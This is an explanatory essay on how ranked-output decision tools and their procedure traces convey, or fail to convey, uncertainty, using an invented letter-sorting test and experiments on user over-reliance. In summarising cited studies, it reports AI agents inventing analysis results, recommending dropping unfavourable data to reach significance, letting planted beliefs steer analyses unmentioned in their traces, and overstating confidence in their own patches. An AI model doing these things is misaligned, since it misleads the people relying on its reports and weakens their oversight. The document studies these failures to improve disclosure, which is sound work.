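# Transparency in ranked-output decision support: what users should be told about uncertainty

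## What a ranked list and its trace tell the user

A ranked-output system is decision-support software that scores several options and lists them from best to worst for a person who then chooses. The options may be job applicants, possible diagnoses, AI models, schools or suppliers. Many such systems also provide a procedure trace, a record of the steps that led to the list. A user may read dozens of correct steps in a trace and still not know how likely the order is to be right, or whether it holds for their case.

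Hiring is probably the most familiar use. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), recruitment software has moved from matching one person with one job to producing ranked lists, and then to workflows that gather evidence and help prepare a shortlist. One vendor, Eightfold AI, sells candidate ranking tools to major US employers, according to a January 2026 complaint (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that the company scored applicants from zero to five and discarded low-ranked ones before a person had seen their applications (National Law Review, *AI Hiring Under Fire*, 2026). Eightfold disputes the claims (Fortune, 2026).

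In medicine, the options are possible explanations of an illness. MYCIN, a program Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, scored each organism that might be responsible by the strength of the evidence for it. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which a single rule would give 0.8 to one family of bacteria and 0.1 to a species outside that family. Sorting the candidates by score produces a short diagnosis list.

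Leaderboards are public tables that rank AI models by their scores on a shared test. Researchers use them to report progress, and the rankings also help people choose a model. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) points out that leaderboards usually give each model's rank as a single value with no indication of its uncertainty.

### Six tools and 200 letters

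An invented example has the same structure and is small enough to check by hand. An office wants software that sends each incoming letter to the right department, so it asks a software assistant to compare six tools. The assistant runs all six on the same 200 letters, each of which someone has already labelled with the right department. It counts the correct answers and returns this list, along with a trace of 40 steps.

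| Rank | Tool | Correct out of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 168 | 84.0% |
| 2 | B | 165 | 82.5% |
| 3 | C | 164 | 82.0% |
| 4 | D | 161 | 80.5% |
| 5 | E | 152 | 76.0% |
| 6 | F | 140 | 70.0% |

Tool B costs half as much as tool A. The office has to decide whether A's first place is worth the extra money.

### Four kinds of information

A user in this position may want to know how the assistant produced the list, why each tool has its rank, how uncertain the scores and their order are, and where the ranking applies. Designers often call all of this "transparency", but it helps to separate the four because a system can fully provide some and omit the rest.

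The trace describes how the system produced the list. It may be an execution log, a written rationale, or a mixture of both. The software records an execution log as it runs, including inputs, code, calls to other tools, and results. A model writes a rationale to describe or justify its steps, but this text may not match what the model computed.

In the letter test, the scoring method is nearly enough to explain why an option stands where it does. A comes first because 168 is the largest count. With a weighted score, the method explains less, because an attribute can be part of the score and still have little effect on the order. *A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018) describes Ranking Facts, a web tool that attaches a label to a ranking. One part of the label, Recipe, gives the scoring method, for instance each attribute and its weight. Another, Ingredients,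 lists the attributes most strongly associated with a high position. In the paper's ranking of computer science departments, the average score on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study, was in the Recipe but made little difference to the outcome, since the top ten departments had much the same GRE scores as the whole field. Someone who read only the Recipe would have overestimated the GRE's influence.

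The method and the reasons for a ranking don't determine how uncertain its order is. Suppose the assistant had tested the six tools on either 20 letters or 20,000. In both cases, the trace could have the same 40 correct steps, and A could rank first because it had the highest count, but the order would deserve very different levels of confidence. A statistician could calculate the uncertainty from the counts in the trace, but most users are not statisticians, so they would not learn this from the trace alone.

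Ranking Facts covers this in a part named Stability. In its detailed view, the tool fits a line to the scores in ranked order and labels the ranking unstable if the slope is shallow (0.25 or lower in the published example), because a small change in closely packed scores would reorder the list. This warning is useful, but the slope measures only how close the scores are, not how much data they are based on, so a gap of 1.5 points looks the same after 200 letters as after 20,000. Yang and colleagues mention modeling the uncertainty in the data as an alternative.

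The ranking's limits of use separate the cases, purposes and period for which someone has shown it to hold from those for which nobody has. If all 200 letters in the test were typed, the test gives no evidence about handwritten ones, however carefully the assistant ran it. Even a statistician could not recover the missing information from the counts.

The leaderboard case shows that such limits can matter within a single test. Neuhof and Benjamini analysed the results of 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. The models fell into several distinct groups on clinical knowledge, but almost all of them were statistically equivalent on virology. A laboratory that used the overall ranking to pick a model for virology would be relying on differences that hardly exist in that subject.

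The problem is harder in hiring, because a ranking built for one purpose can be used for another. A system may have learned from clicks and applications, and Zhao and Wei observe that such data mix up who saw a posting, who wanted the job and who was qualified for it. They add that measures of ranking quality assess the order of a list, not whether the evidence behind it is true. A system's success at predicting who will respond is therefore weak evidence that it can predict who will do the job well. No part of Ranking Facts covers these limits (the remaining parts deal with fairness and diversity), although Yang and colleagues start from the concern that people increasingly use algorithmic results outside their original context.

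One could object that a proper explanation would include all this anyway. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, takes roughly that view. One of its principles, knowledge limits, requires a system to identify cases for which it was not designed or in which its answers are unreliable. By this standard, a trace alone is an incomplete explanation. In the report's example, a program that identifies birds is given a picture of an apple and should report that it found no bird, which tells the user about a limit of use. If the picture shows a blurred bird, the program should report that the image is too poor to name the species, which tells the user about uncertainty.

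The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, since the same report distinguishes explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, and that distinction is the one that matters for a trace. Explanation accuracy is whether an explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output, while decision accuracy is whether the output is right. An explanation can therefore be accurate even when the system's answer is wrong.

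### From rule traces to uncertainty

Since at least MYCIN, developers have answered the question of whether users can rely on a program's output by showing how the program produced it. MYCIN applied several hundred if-then rules collected from experts, and a rule prompted each question it asked the physician. Edward Shortliffe, one of its developers, added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP to help with debugging. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, the group then noticed that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. The first journal article on MYCIN, published in 1973, described the program with this feature.

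Randall Davis, who joined the project soon afterwards, turned the command into two, WHY and HOW. WHY moved up the chain of reasoning towards the program's main goal, and HOW moved down to the facts and rules that supported a conclusion. Both used a log of every goal the program had pursued and every rule that had succeeded or failed. In the consultation that Scott and colleagues print, the user asks how the program established a laboratory finding. The program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question where the user had supplied it.

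This account of method and reasons is hard to fault, and it let a physician catch a rule that did not suit the patient. MYCIN also had numbers for uncertainty, but the 0.8 attached to a rule was a certainty factor, which Scott and colleagues define as the strength of belief in the conclusion if the rule's conditions were definitely true. It expressed a judgement built into the rule. To decide how far to rely on the list, a physician would need to know how often the program was right when it put this organism first, which WHY and HOW could not show.

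No one designed these explanations to warn users how often the advice is wrong. The retrospective gives five reasons for wanting a program to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. None of these is to give such a warning, and the last two are, if anything, reasons to leave it out.

The explicit argument that users are owed information about uncertainty came much later, in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020), presented at a conference in May 2021. It starts from the purpose of transparency, which is to let people understand, improve and contest a system's predictions. Bhatt and colleagues argue that researchers had mostly treated explainability, the giving of reasons for a model's behaviour, as a stand-in for that whole purpose. Yet a person can know the reasons for a prediction and still be unable to tell whether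 the model is wrong or lacks the information the task requires. Uncertainty estimates address this directly, so Bhatt and colleagues count them as a separate form of transparency that complements explanation. Without these estimates, people tend to give every output the same weight. They then over-rely on some outputs (acting on them when they are wrong or do not support the choice) and under-rely on others (rejecting or ignoring them when they are right).

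They add the condition that the estimates must be well calibrated, meaning that events given an 85% chance should happen about 85% of the time. Otherwise, the system gives users false information about itself. They also grant that correct figures can do harm. In their hypothetical example of a tool for staging breast cancer, the error bars are so wide that many healthy patients fall within the range for early disease, so doctors override the tool every time.

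Bhatt and colleagues were writing mainly about single predictions, but their argument seems even stronger for rankings, because a ranked list doesn't show the size of the gaps. In the letter test, half a point separates B from C and six points separate E from F, yet both pairs are one line apart in the list. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) describes the everyday consequences: a student may choose a school based on noise, or money may go to a hospital whose top rank is unstable.

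In *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 92 papers and concluded that research still handles the various sources of uncertainty largely in isolation. They write that traditional explanation methods often omit uncertainty altogether, which may create an "illusion of certainty". Experiments can test whether a trace has this effect on its readers.

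### Sampling error and the 95% interval

The office already knows where the 200 test letters belong, so the test is useful only as a guide to letters that have yet to arrive. If the assistant had drawn a different 200 letters from the same post, they would have included a few more easy ones or a few more hard ones, and tool A might have scored 81% or 87%. The difference between a tool's score on the cases tested and its score on all cases of that kind is called sampling error. It comes from testing only some of the letters, not from anyone's mistake, and it tends to shrink as more letters are tested.

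A 95% interval puts a range around a score to allow for uncertainty. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 943 crimes in a city, with an interval from 933 to 953. For a test score, the 95% means that if the office repeated the whole test many times with fresh letters of the same kind and calculated a range each time, about 95 in every 100 of those ranges would contain the tool's true score. A rank interval gives the positions an option could hold in a list, given the uncertainty in the scores. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) found that most candidates in a job-ranking experiment were indistinguishable once it allowed for such uncertainty.

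An interval of this kind covers only the uncertainty from random sampling. It does not widen if the person who labelled the letters made mistakes, or if next year's post is different.

The office can conclude from its list that A sorted 168 of these letters correctly, three more than B and 28 more than F. The choice of letters is unlikely to explain a gap of 28, but it could explain a gap of three. The list doesn't show which tools belong to the leading group, meaning those that the data cannot separate from the top one. Even if A's lead of 1.5 points were exactly right, the office would be paying twice the price for three more correctly sorted letters in every 200.

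## Reading a procedure trace: what it proves and what it leaves out

Before the office pays double for tool A, it can open the assistant's 40 steps and check them. How much it can establish depends on how much of the trace is execution log and how much is written rationale. The rationale may include reasoning that the language model wrote while working out its answer (often called its chain of thought), a summary of that reasoning, or a justification that the model wrote afterward.

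| Part of the trace | How it comes about | What a reader can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Execution log | The software records it during the run | That a step ran, on which data, and what it returned; with the same data and code, a reader can often repeat it |
| Reasoning text | A model writes it before answering | Whether the stated steps fit together and match the log, but not whether they produced the answer |
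| Summary of reasoning | A model shortens the reasoning text for display | Whether it matches the full text, if the user can open that; otherwise only whether it matches the log |
| Justification | A model writes it after answering | Whether the reasons are true and support the answer, but not whether the system used them |

If the log shows the software running tool B on the 200 letters and counting 165 matches with the labels, a colleague who has the letters and the code can repeat the count. If a justification adds that B is weak on complaints, the colleague can check that against the complaints, but the justification doesn't show that this weakness played any part in the ranking.

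Reported numbers also need checking against the trace, because a reader needs the intermediate outputs to match a reported number to a computed one. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents analyse three datasets without human help. In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports whose results were entirely invented, so the researchers had a second model audit the full transcript of every run. This auditor rejected about a third of the 4,946 runs, for faults such as inventing output or estimating the wrong quantity.

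A designer can also build this match into the system. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff at Meta with A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by showing them to different groups of users. The model picks the procedures and their order, but ordinary code computes every number. The software blocks a report unless each table and figure links to the output of one of those procedures. When the team connected the same agent to a question-and-answer forum, where no template enforced these links, its answers became noticeably less accurate. A language model graded the answers, and the paper doesn't say how much accuracy fell.

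### Does reasoning text reflect the computation?

Researchers call reasoning text faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer. They usually test this by changing something and observing the effect. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes two older sets of experiments. Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in the prompt, for instance by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the multiple-choice options. The bias could change a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after such a change, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning text.

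The effect of reordering options is a particular worry for ranked lists. An assistant that compares tools by reading their descriptions instead of counting correct answers might favour whichever description came first, and this might not appear in its reasoning.

More recent work still finds a gap between the reasoning a model reports and the factors that drive its output. *Lie to Me* (2026), in its review of the research, describes this gap as structural. Its size depends on the model, the task and the reasoning itself, and text that appears faithful can still omit factors that mattered. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines a second gap, between the thinking text and the final answer in open-weight models (those anyone can download), which matters to users who see only the answer. It also cites a more favourable view from a 2025 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI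 models, in which Von Arx, Deng and colleagues argued that reasoning text may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful". These views are compatible, because reasoning text can point a reader to something worth checking, such as a file that failed to open, without proving why A came first.

One experiment shows how a trace can omit a relevant factor. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, but instructed them to hold opposite beliefs about the answer. Two agents got almost identical negative results from a simple regression. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated this as evidence that immigration reduces support. The agent with the pro-immigration belief wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and tried another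 model. That is a reasonable statistical objection, and someone who read only this agent's trace would have no reason to doubt it. Yet the researchers had varied only the belief between the two groups of agents, and neither passage mentions it.

### Six checks on a trace

Few users will read all of a long trace. In their position paper *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) argue that ChatGPT's agent mode displays more steps than users can review, which may make them less inclined to oversee it at all. Checking six things is more practical, starting with the data, because a fault there makes the other checks pointless.

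1. Find the data. The log should identify the 200 letters, their source and any that the assistant left out. It should also show the software opening them, because some agents in Bertran and colleagues' pilot recalled published findings from their training data and never analysed the dataset they had.
2. Look for options that the assistant considered and dropped. The six tools may be the survivors of nine. The assistant may also have tried tool A with ten different settings and every other tool with one, which gave A more chances to score well.
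3. Count the runs. A tool built on a language model can sort the same letter differently on different occasions, so a single run may be lucky. Several runs are better, provided the assistant reports them all and not just the best.
4. Mark the choices that could have gone another way, such as how to score a letter that concerns two departments.
5. Find the rule for stopping. A test of 200 letters planned in advance is different from one in which the assistant kept adding letters until A was ahead.
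6. Check whether someone fixed the measure of success before seeing any results. The share of letters sorted correctly is one measure, and the number of urgent letters sent astray is another that might favour a different tool. Dated log entries can settle which came first, the measure or the scores.

A reader can answer these questions from a log only if it covers the whole job. If the log begins with the final run, the reader can't tell what the assistant tried earlier, and should treat those checks as failed until someone supplies the missing part.

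### How an undisclosed choice can decide the winner

The scoring of a few awkward letters could change the result. Suppose ten of the 200 letters each concern two departments, and the person who labelled them picked one. Tool A matched the label on nine of the ten and tool B on four. A leads by 168 to 165 if these letters are included, but B leads by 161 to 159 if the assistant leaves them out as ambiguous. Both decisions are defensible, and in either case the trace would contain correct arithmetic and a clear winner.

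Statisticians call this branching set of reasonable analyses the garden of forking paths. Agents choose among such paths on any task that the user hasn't fully specified. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The teacher reviews the agent's actions and confirms that they match the website. On arrival, the school owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. To catch this from the trace, the teacher would have had to notice the assumption and know that residency affected the price.

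An agentic path map shows the route an agent took alongside the routes it did not take and their results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea on 48 people who knew some statistics, using two datasets for which defensible analyses gave results ranging from positive to negative. Participants gave less weight to an extreme result when they could see alternatives. They rarely thought of alternatives themselves, and only six named a specific different variable or model when asked what they would try next.

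The choice of path can change a result substantially. Each agent in Miao and colleagues' study fitted 100 statistical models, in ten rounds of ten, and reported one. After the first round, agents with opposite beliefs had nearly the same results. The gap widened as they used earlier results to decide what to try, and widened again when they chose which model to report. On the immigration question, the gap reached 72% of that between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data to remove any connection between immigration and attitudes to welfare.

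Reviewers who saw only a summary of the chosen analysis mostly found nothing seriously wrong. Across four research questions, an AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports. Three-person panels of human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and 31 passed by majority. The experts agreed only loosely with one another, so a pass is weak evidence of quality. Still, the AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between the opposing sides, so it is unlikely that one side was simply doing worse work.

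Bertran and colleagues likewise found that analyses that passed their audit reached opposite conclusions from the same data. But telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, while telling it to look for supporting results made a large one. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 models, which may have given a belief more opportunities to affect the result. Both studies estimated effects rather than ranking options. Rankings are probably more sensitive, since a small change in an estimate can reverse the order of two close options.

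At Meta, the bias came from users. Daley and colleagues report that experimenters wanted positive results, and that some asked the agent to find any seven-day period in which the result was statistically significant. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended removing the readings from unfavourable days. Each further search takes seconds and adds another chance of a false positive. A log showing only the significant week would be accurate but would omit the other searches. The team now audits completed sessions for such searches. It allows users to search any of the data when debugging, but wants launch decisions to rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the experimenters fixed beforehand.

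Disclosure can include the paths as well as the rule. Miao and colleagues propose an m-value, the probability that an analysis path would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents sample and log many plausible paths. In the human immigration study, they found that 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range. This figure depends on a judgement about which paths are plausible. For the letter test, the assistant could rerank the tools under each defensible scoring rule and report how often A stayed first.

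### When the system states its own confidence

Some systems attach a confidence figure to their output, which a user could easily mistake for the missing information about uncertainty. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such figures on 100 programming tasks randomly drawn from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A coding agent wrote a patch for each task. A second agent, built on the same model, then read the task and the patch, explored the code without access to the test results, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

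With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the patches were correct. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimates were also poor at separating good patches from bad ones. Given one correct and one failed patch, the GPT reviewer would score the correct one higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

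The researchers then tried an adversarial prompt, which told the reviewing agent to find bugs before estimating a patch's chance of success. This cut overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. The share of failed patches that agents gave at least a 70% chance fell from 72% under the standard prompt to 45% under the adversarial one. In one case, the standard reviewer gave an 85% chance to a one-line fix that failed. The adversarial reviewer gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

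With this improvement, GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on correct patches and 12 on failed ones, so the agent became more pessimistic without getting better at telling them apart. A standard statistical correction of the original estimates fixed their average level more accurately than the new prompt did. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failed patches than for correct ones, which suggests that they were finding real faults, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

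Agreement between models was no more reliable. When the agents made their predictions before any attempt at the task, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Jang and Sundar warn that users may treat agreement among agents as a sign of credibility, and they want systems to explain whether the agents were independent.

These were programming tasks and models from around the start of 2026, so the size of the error may differ for newer systems or for rankings. But a designer who wants to print "90% confident" beside tool A should first check against past cases that the system's figures are well calibrated.

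### What biologists checked

In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Each spent about an hour directing Claude Science, Anthropic's agent, on their own data. The researchers recorded what the scientists consulted when assessing the agent's work.

| Source consulted | Recorded events | Scientists, out of 10 |
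|---|---|---|
| Raw or processed images | 101 | 10 |
| The agent's written explanation | 50 | 10 |
| Plots and tables | 33 | 9 |
| Code | 31 | 8 |
| Checks by a built-in AI reviewer | 18 | 7 |
| Their own prior knowledge | 14 | 5 |

About half of the inspections were glances. The AI reviewer's checks got even less attention, with 13 of the 18 events being glances. Eight of the ten scientists had trouble following what the agent was doing as it ran. All ten said a full explanation and the code would not be enough for them to trust a result they could not see, and four opened their data in napari, an image viewer outside the system. One of them suspected an error, compared the output with the original image, and concluded the agent had been right.

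Hugie and colleagues did not audit the results, so nobody knows how many errors got past these checks. At least one problem did during the session, when a scientist attributed unusually large cells to the tissue, but the agent had chosen an unsuitable method for outlining cells. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, and found that some also took shortcuts, treating passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct.

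The office cannot check its ranking the way a biologist can check a cell outline against the image of the cell. It can check each of A's 168 correct answers against the label, but not how A will do on future post.

Even if the trace passes all six checks, repeating the test could put a different tool first. Suppose the letters are typical of the office's post, and the assistant dropped no tools, reported every run, fixed the scoring and the number of letters in advance, and counted correctly. The office then repeats the same 40 steps on the next 200 letters, and B gets 167 right and A gets 164. Both traces are correct and complete.

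## How traces and list order change users' judgement

If an office saw only one of those two traces, whether it was cautious about the order would depend on how people respond to a detailed record and to seeing one option at the top of a list. Researchers have tested both responses, mostly in separate experiments.

An experimenter has to know which outputs are wrong to measure over-reliance. Asking people how much they trust a system isn't enough, because high trust is appropriate when the system is usually right.

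### Five ways to present an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked 125 high-school graduates to judge whether a model's answers to exam problems were correct. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, of which four were right and four wrong. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. Participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

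The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the question and the answer. Each of the other four also saw one type of explanation, which was either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, so they did not record how R1 had reached its answer.

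Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are actually wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

The trace group judged 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and accepted 75 of the right answers and 54 of the wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 54/129, or 42%. Over-reliance, the share of wrong answers that were accepted, was 54/100, or 54%. False trust depends heavily on how often the system is right. If R1 had been right nine times in ten and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust would have been 7%, but over-reliance would still have been 54%.

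| What participants saw | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 46.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 49.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
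| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Accuracy here is the share of all judgements that were correct. The paper's tables differ slightly, and the figures above are the ones that fit the published confidence intervals. In its main results, accuracy is 60.4% for both the trace and the two-sided explanation. Those results also imply that people rejected about 47% of wrong answers when shown only the answer and 45% when shown the trace. The differences between the tables are too small to affect the interpretation.

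### Do traces persuade without informing?

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. Their data don't really show this for traces. People who saw the trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. If the trace had only persuaded people, both shares should have risen. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was 6 points with the answer alone and 21 points with the trace, the same as with the two-sided explanation.

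The false trust results have the same problem. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues suggest that these participants knew too little to judge a bare answer. That is plausible, but the high baseline rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that traces significantly increased false trust over this baseline. The paper also says that only the two-sided explanation brought false trust below the baseline, but all four kinds of explanation did.

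Before seeing each answer, participants also said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they could not, which is the situation most like the office's, the trace group did best, with 58.9% accuracy and 43.9% false trust. The two-sided group had 56.7% accuracy and 45.9% false trust, and the answer-only group had 46.7% and 54.3%. The two-sided explanation did best when participants thought they might solve the problem given more time.

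There is better support for the persuasion claim in a question that participants answered after each judgement, about whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. The published percentages can be turned back into counts for the trace group:

| Did the trace help? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| No | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

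People accepted nearly every answer when they found the trace helpful, including 84% of the wrong ones, and were much more selective when they did not. This is consistent with the idea that a trace that reads well makes people less careful. However, they rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

The significance tests are inconclusive. Palod and colleagues compared each of the other groups with the two-sided group, so they report no test of the trace against the answer alone. A simple test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the rise in right answers accepted and about 0.14 for overall accuracy. A p-value of 0.03 means that a difference at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the trace had no effect. Both calculations treat the judgements as independent,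 but each person made several, so the correct p-values are probably higher.

The paper's own tests use a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. Of 12 comparisons of people's judgements, two were significant. People who saw only the answer were less accurate than the two-sided group (p = 0.032), and people who saw only an argument for the answer accepted more wrong answers than the two-sided group (p = 0.017). The accuracy result depends on the regression. Without it, the difference is 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. The trace and two-sided groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they accepted right or wrong answers.

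A designer can safely conclude from this experiment only that showing a trace did not help people catch wrong answers, since they rejected 46% of them with or without it. The trace seemed to help people recognise right answers, but this benefit may not carry over to a ranking. In a maths problem, the working may show the error that makes the answer wrong, such as a dropped sign or an abrupt guess. In the letter test, the trace that puts A first is as sound as the one that puts B first, so there is no such error to find.

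### Arguments for and against

A two-sided explanation may improve on a trace. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides methods for reducing over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Giving both sides is a method of the first kind, and displaying uncertainty is one of the second.

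In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. Compared with the trace group, people who read both sides rejected about seven more wrong answers in every hundred but also accepted about seven fewer right ones, so the two groups were equally accurate. If the difference is real, the two-sided explanation made people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That caution is still useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, for example when a hospital is choosing a treatment.

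The quality of the objections may limit this method. In the paper's printed example, R1 solved an integral correctly, but the argument against its answer warned that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or make an error in integration by parts. R1 had done neither. A model can write objections like these about any answer, so they don't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. For the letter test, an assistant could raise the specific, true objection that A's lead over B rests on three letters out of 200.

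*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving reasons against an answer only when the user's trust is high. It hypothesizes that this would reduce over-reliance without an equal increase in under-reliance. It cites earlier experiments in which evidence for alternatives reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary supporting explanations. A system would first have to estimate the user's trust, which is harder than showing everyone the same short warning.

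### Physicians and visible tool use

A trace that shows real tool calls might deserve more confidence than reasoning text alone, since a reader can at least check a search result or a calculation. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of trace using 315 cases with images from medical exams and textbooks. OpenAI's o3 model answered the cases once with tools such as literature search and once without them. An older model, GPT-4o, answered directly without showing any reasoning. Three physicians from different institutions assessed the results without knowing which system had produced them.

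The physicians preferred the trace with tool use in 265 of 315 cases (84.1%). The other 50 may include cases in which they rejected both traces, which they were allowed to do. They most often preferred the trace with tool use because the model had cited literature or guidelines (119 cases). The other reasons were that it had pointed to the relevant part of an image (69), corrected itself (66) or used a clinical calculator (11).

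These are sensible things to look for in a trace, but the model with tools included the reference answer in only 34.9% of cases, about 110 of the 315. Even if the physicians preferred its trace in all 110, at least 155 of the 265 traces they preferred must have led to a wrong answer. The physicians were comparing two traces, so their preference doesn't mean they would have acted on all 155. But traces can be better than the alternative on logic, evidence and clarity and still lead to a wrong answer more often than not.

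Yan and colleagues also tried to measure over-reliance. The physicians ranked the three systems' final outputs by how willing they were to adopt them, and the researchers counted a wrong output in first place as over-reliance. This happened for 23.9% of the wrong outputs with tools (49 cases) and 27.4% without (67 cases). They report a significant advantage for the version with tools, but their test combines over-reliance with aversion (right outputs not ranked first). A simple test of the over-reliance figures alone gives a p-value of about 0.4, so the data are compatible with no difference.

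The larger problem is that physicians have to rank one of the three outputs first in every case, even if all three are wrong and they would use none of them. The study would still record one instance of over-reliance. A physician who ranked the outputs at random would put each system first a third of the time, and so show an over-reliance rate of about 33% without trusting any of them. Both reported rates are lower than this.

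The same rule can record aversion where there is none. If both versions of o3 give the right answer, only one can come first, and the study counts the other as distrusted. This may account for much of the difference in aversion between o3 with tools (4.6%) and without (52.9%). A forced ranking can also hide over-reliance, because a physician might be willing to act on two wrong outputs and the method can count only one. Asking about each output separately, as Palod and colleagues did with their yes-or-no question, avoids these problems.

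### Missing steps and confident wording

When a trace leaves out a ranking's uncertainty, its fault is an omission rather than a false statement, and readers seem to be bad at noticing omissions. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers one picture of a social situation, with a short description, a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers started with sound reasoning and, for most participants, introduced one fault by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated how much they would trust the system on a scale from 1 to 7.

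| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Around 60% of people did not report the missing step, even though the researchers had asked them directly about errors, a prompt that someone choosing a tool does not get. Average trust was 3.12 when participants missed a fault of any kind, close to the level for sound reasoning, and 1.99 when they reported one. This correlation may partly exist because people who distrusted the system from the start were more likely to find fault with it.

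Park and colleagues accept that participants may have thought some missing steps too obvious to need stating, which could have lowered the detection rate. That would not justify leaving out how reliable a ranking's order is, though, because readers cannot work this out from common sense. Similarly, in the path-map experiment described earlier, people who saw one analysis rarely thought of alternatives themselves.

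People also reported more errors when they had reason to dislike the verdict. The missing step was reported by 31% of people when the verdict matched the benchmark's label, which reflects what most annotators thought, and by 48% when it went against the label. But false alarms on sound reasoning also rose, from 4% to 27%. After subtracting these, people were no better at spotting a missing step when the verdict went against the label. Disagreement apparently made them more likely to report an error whether or not there was one. An office that had hoped tool A would win might likewise be slow to question a trace that favours it.

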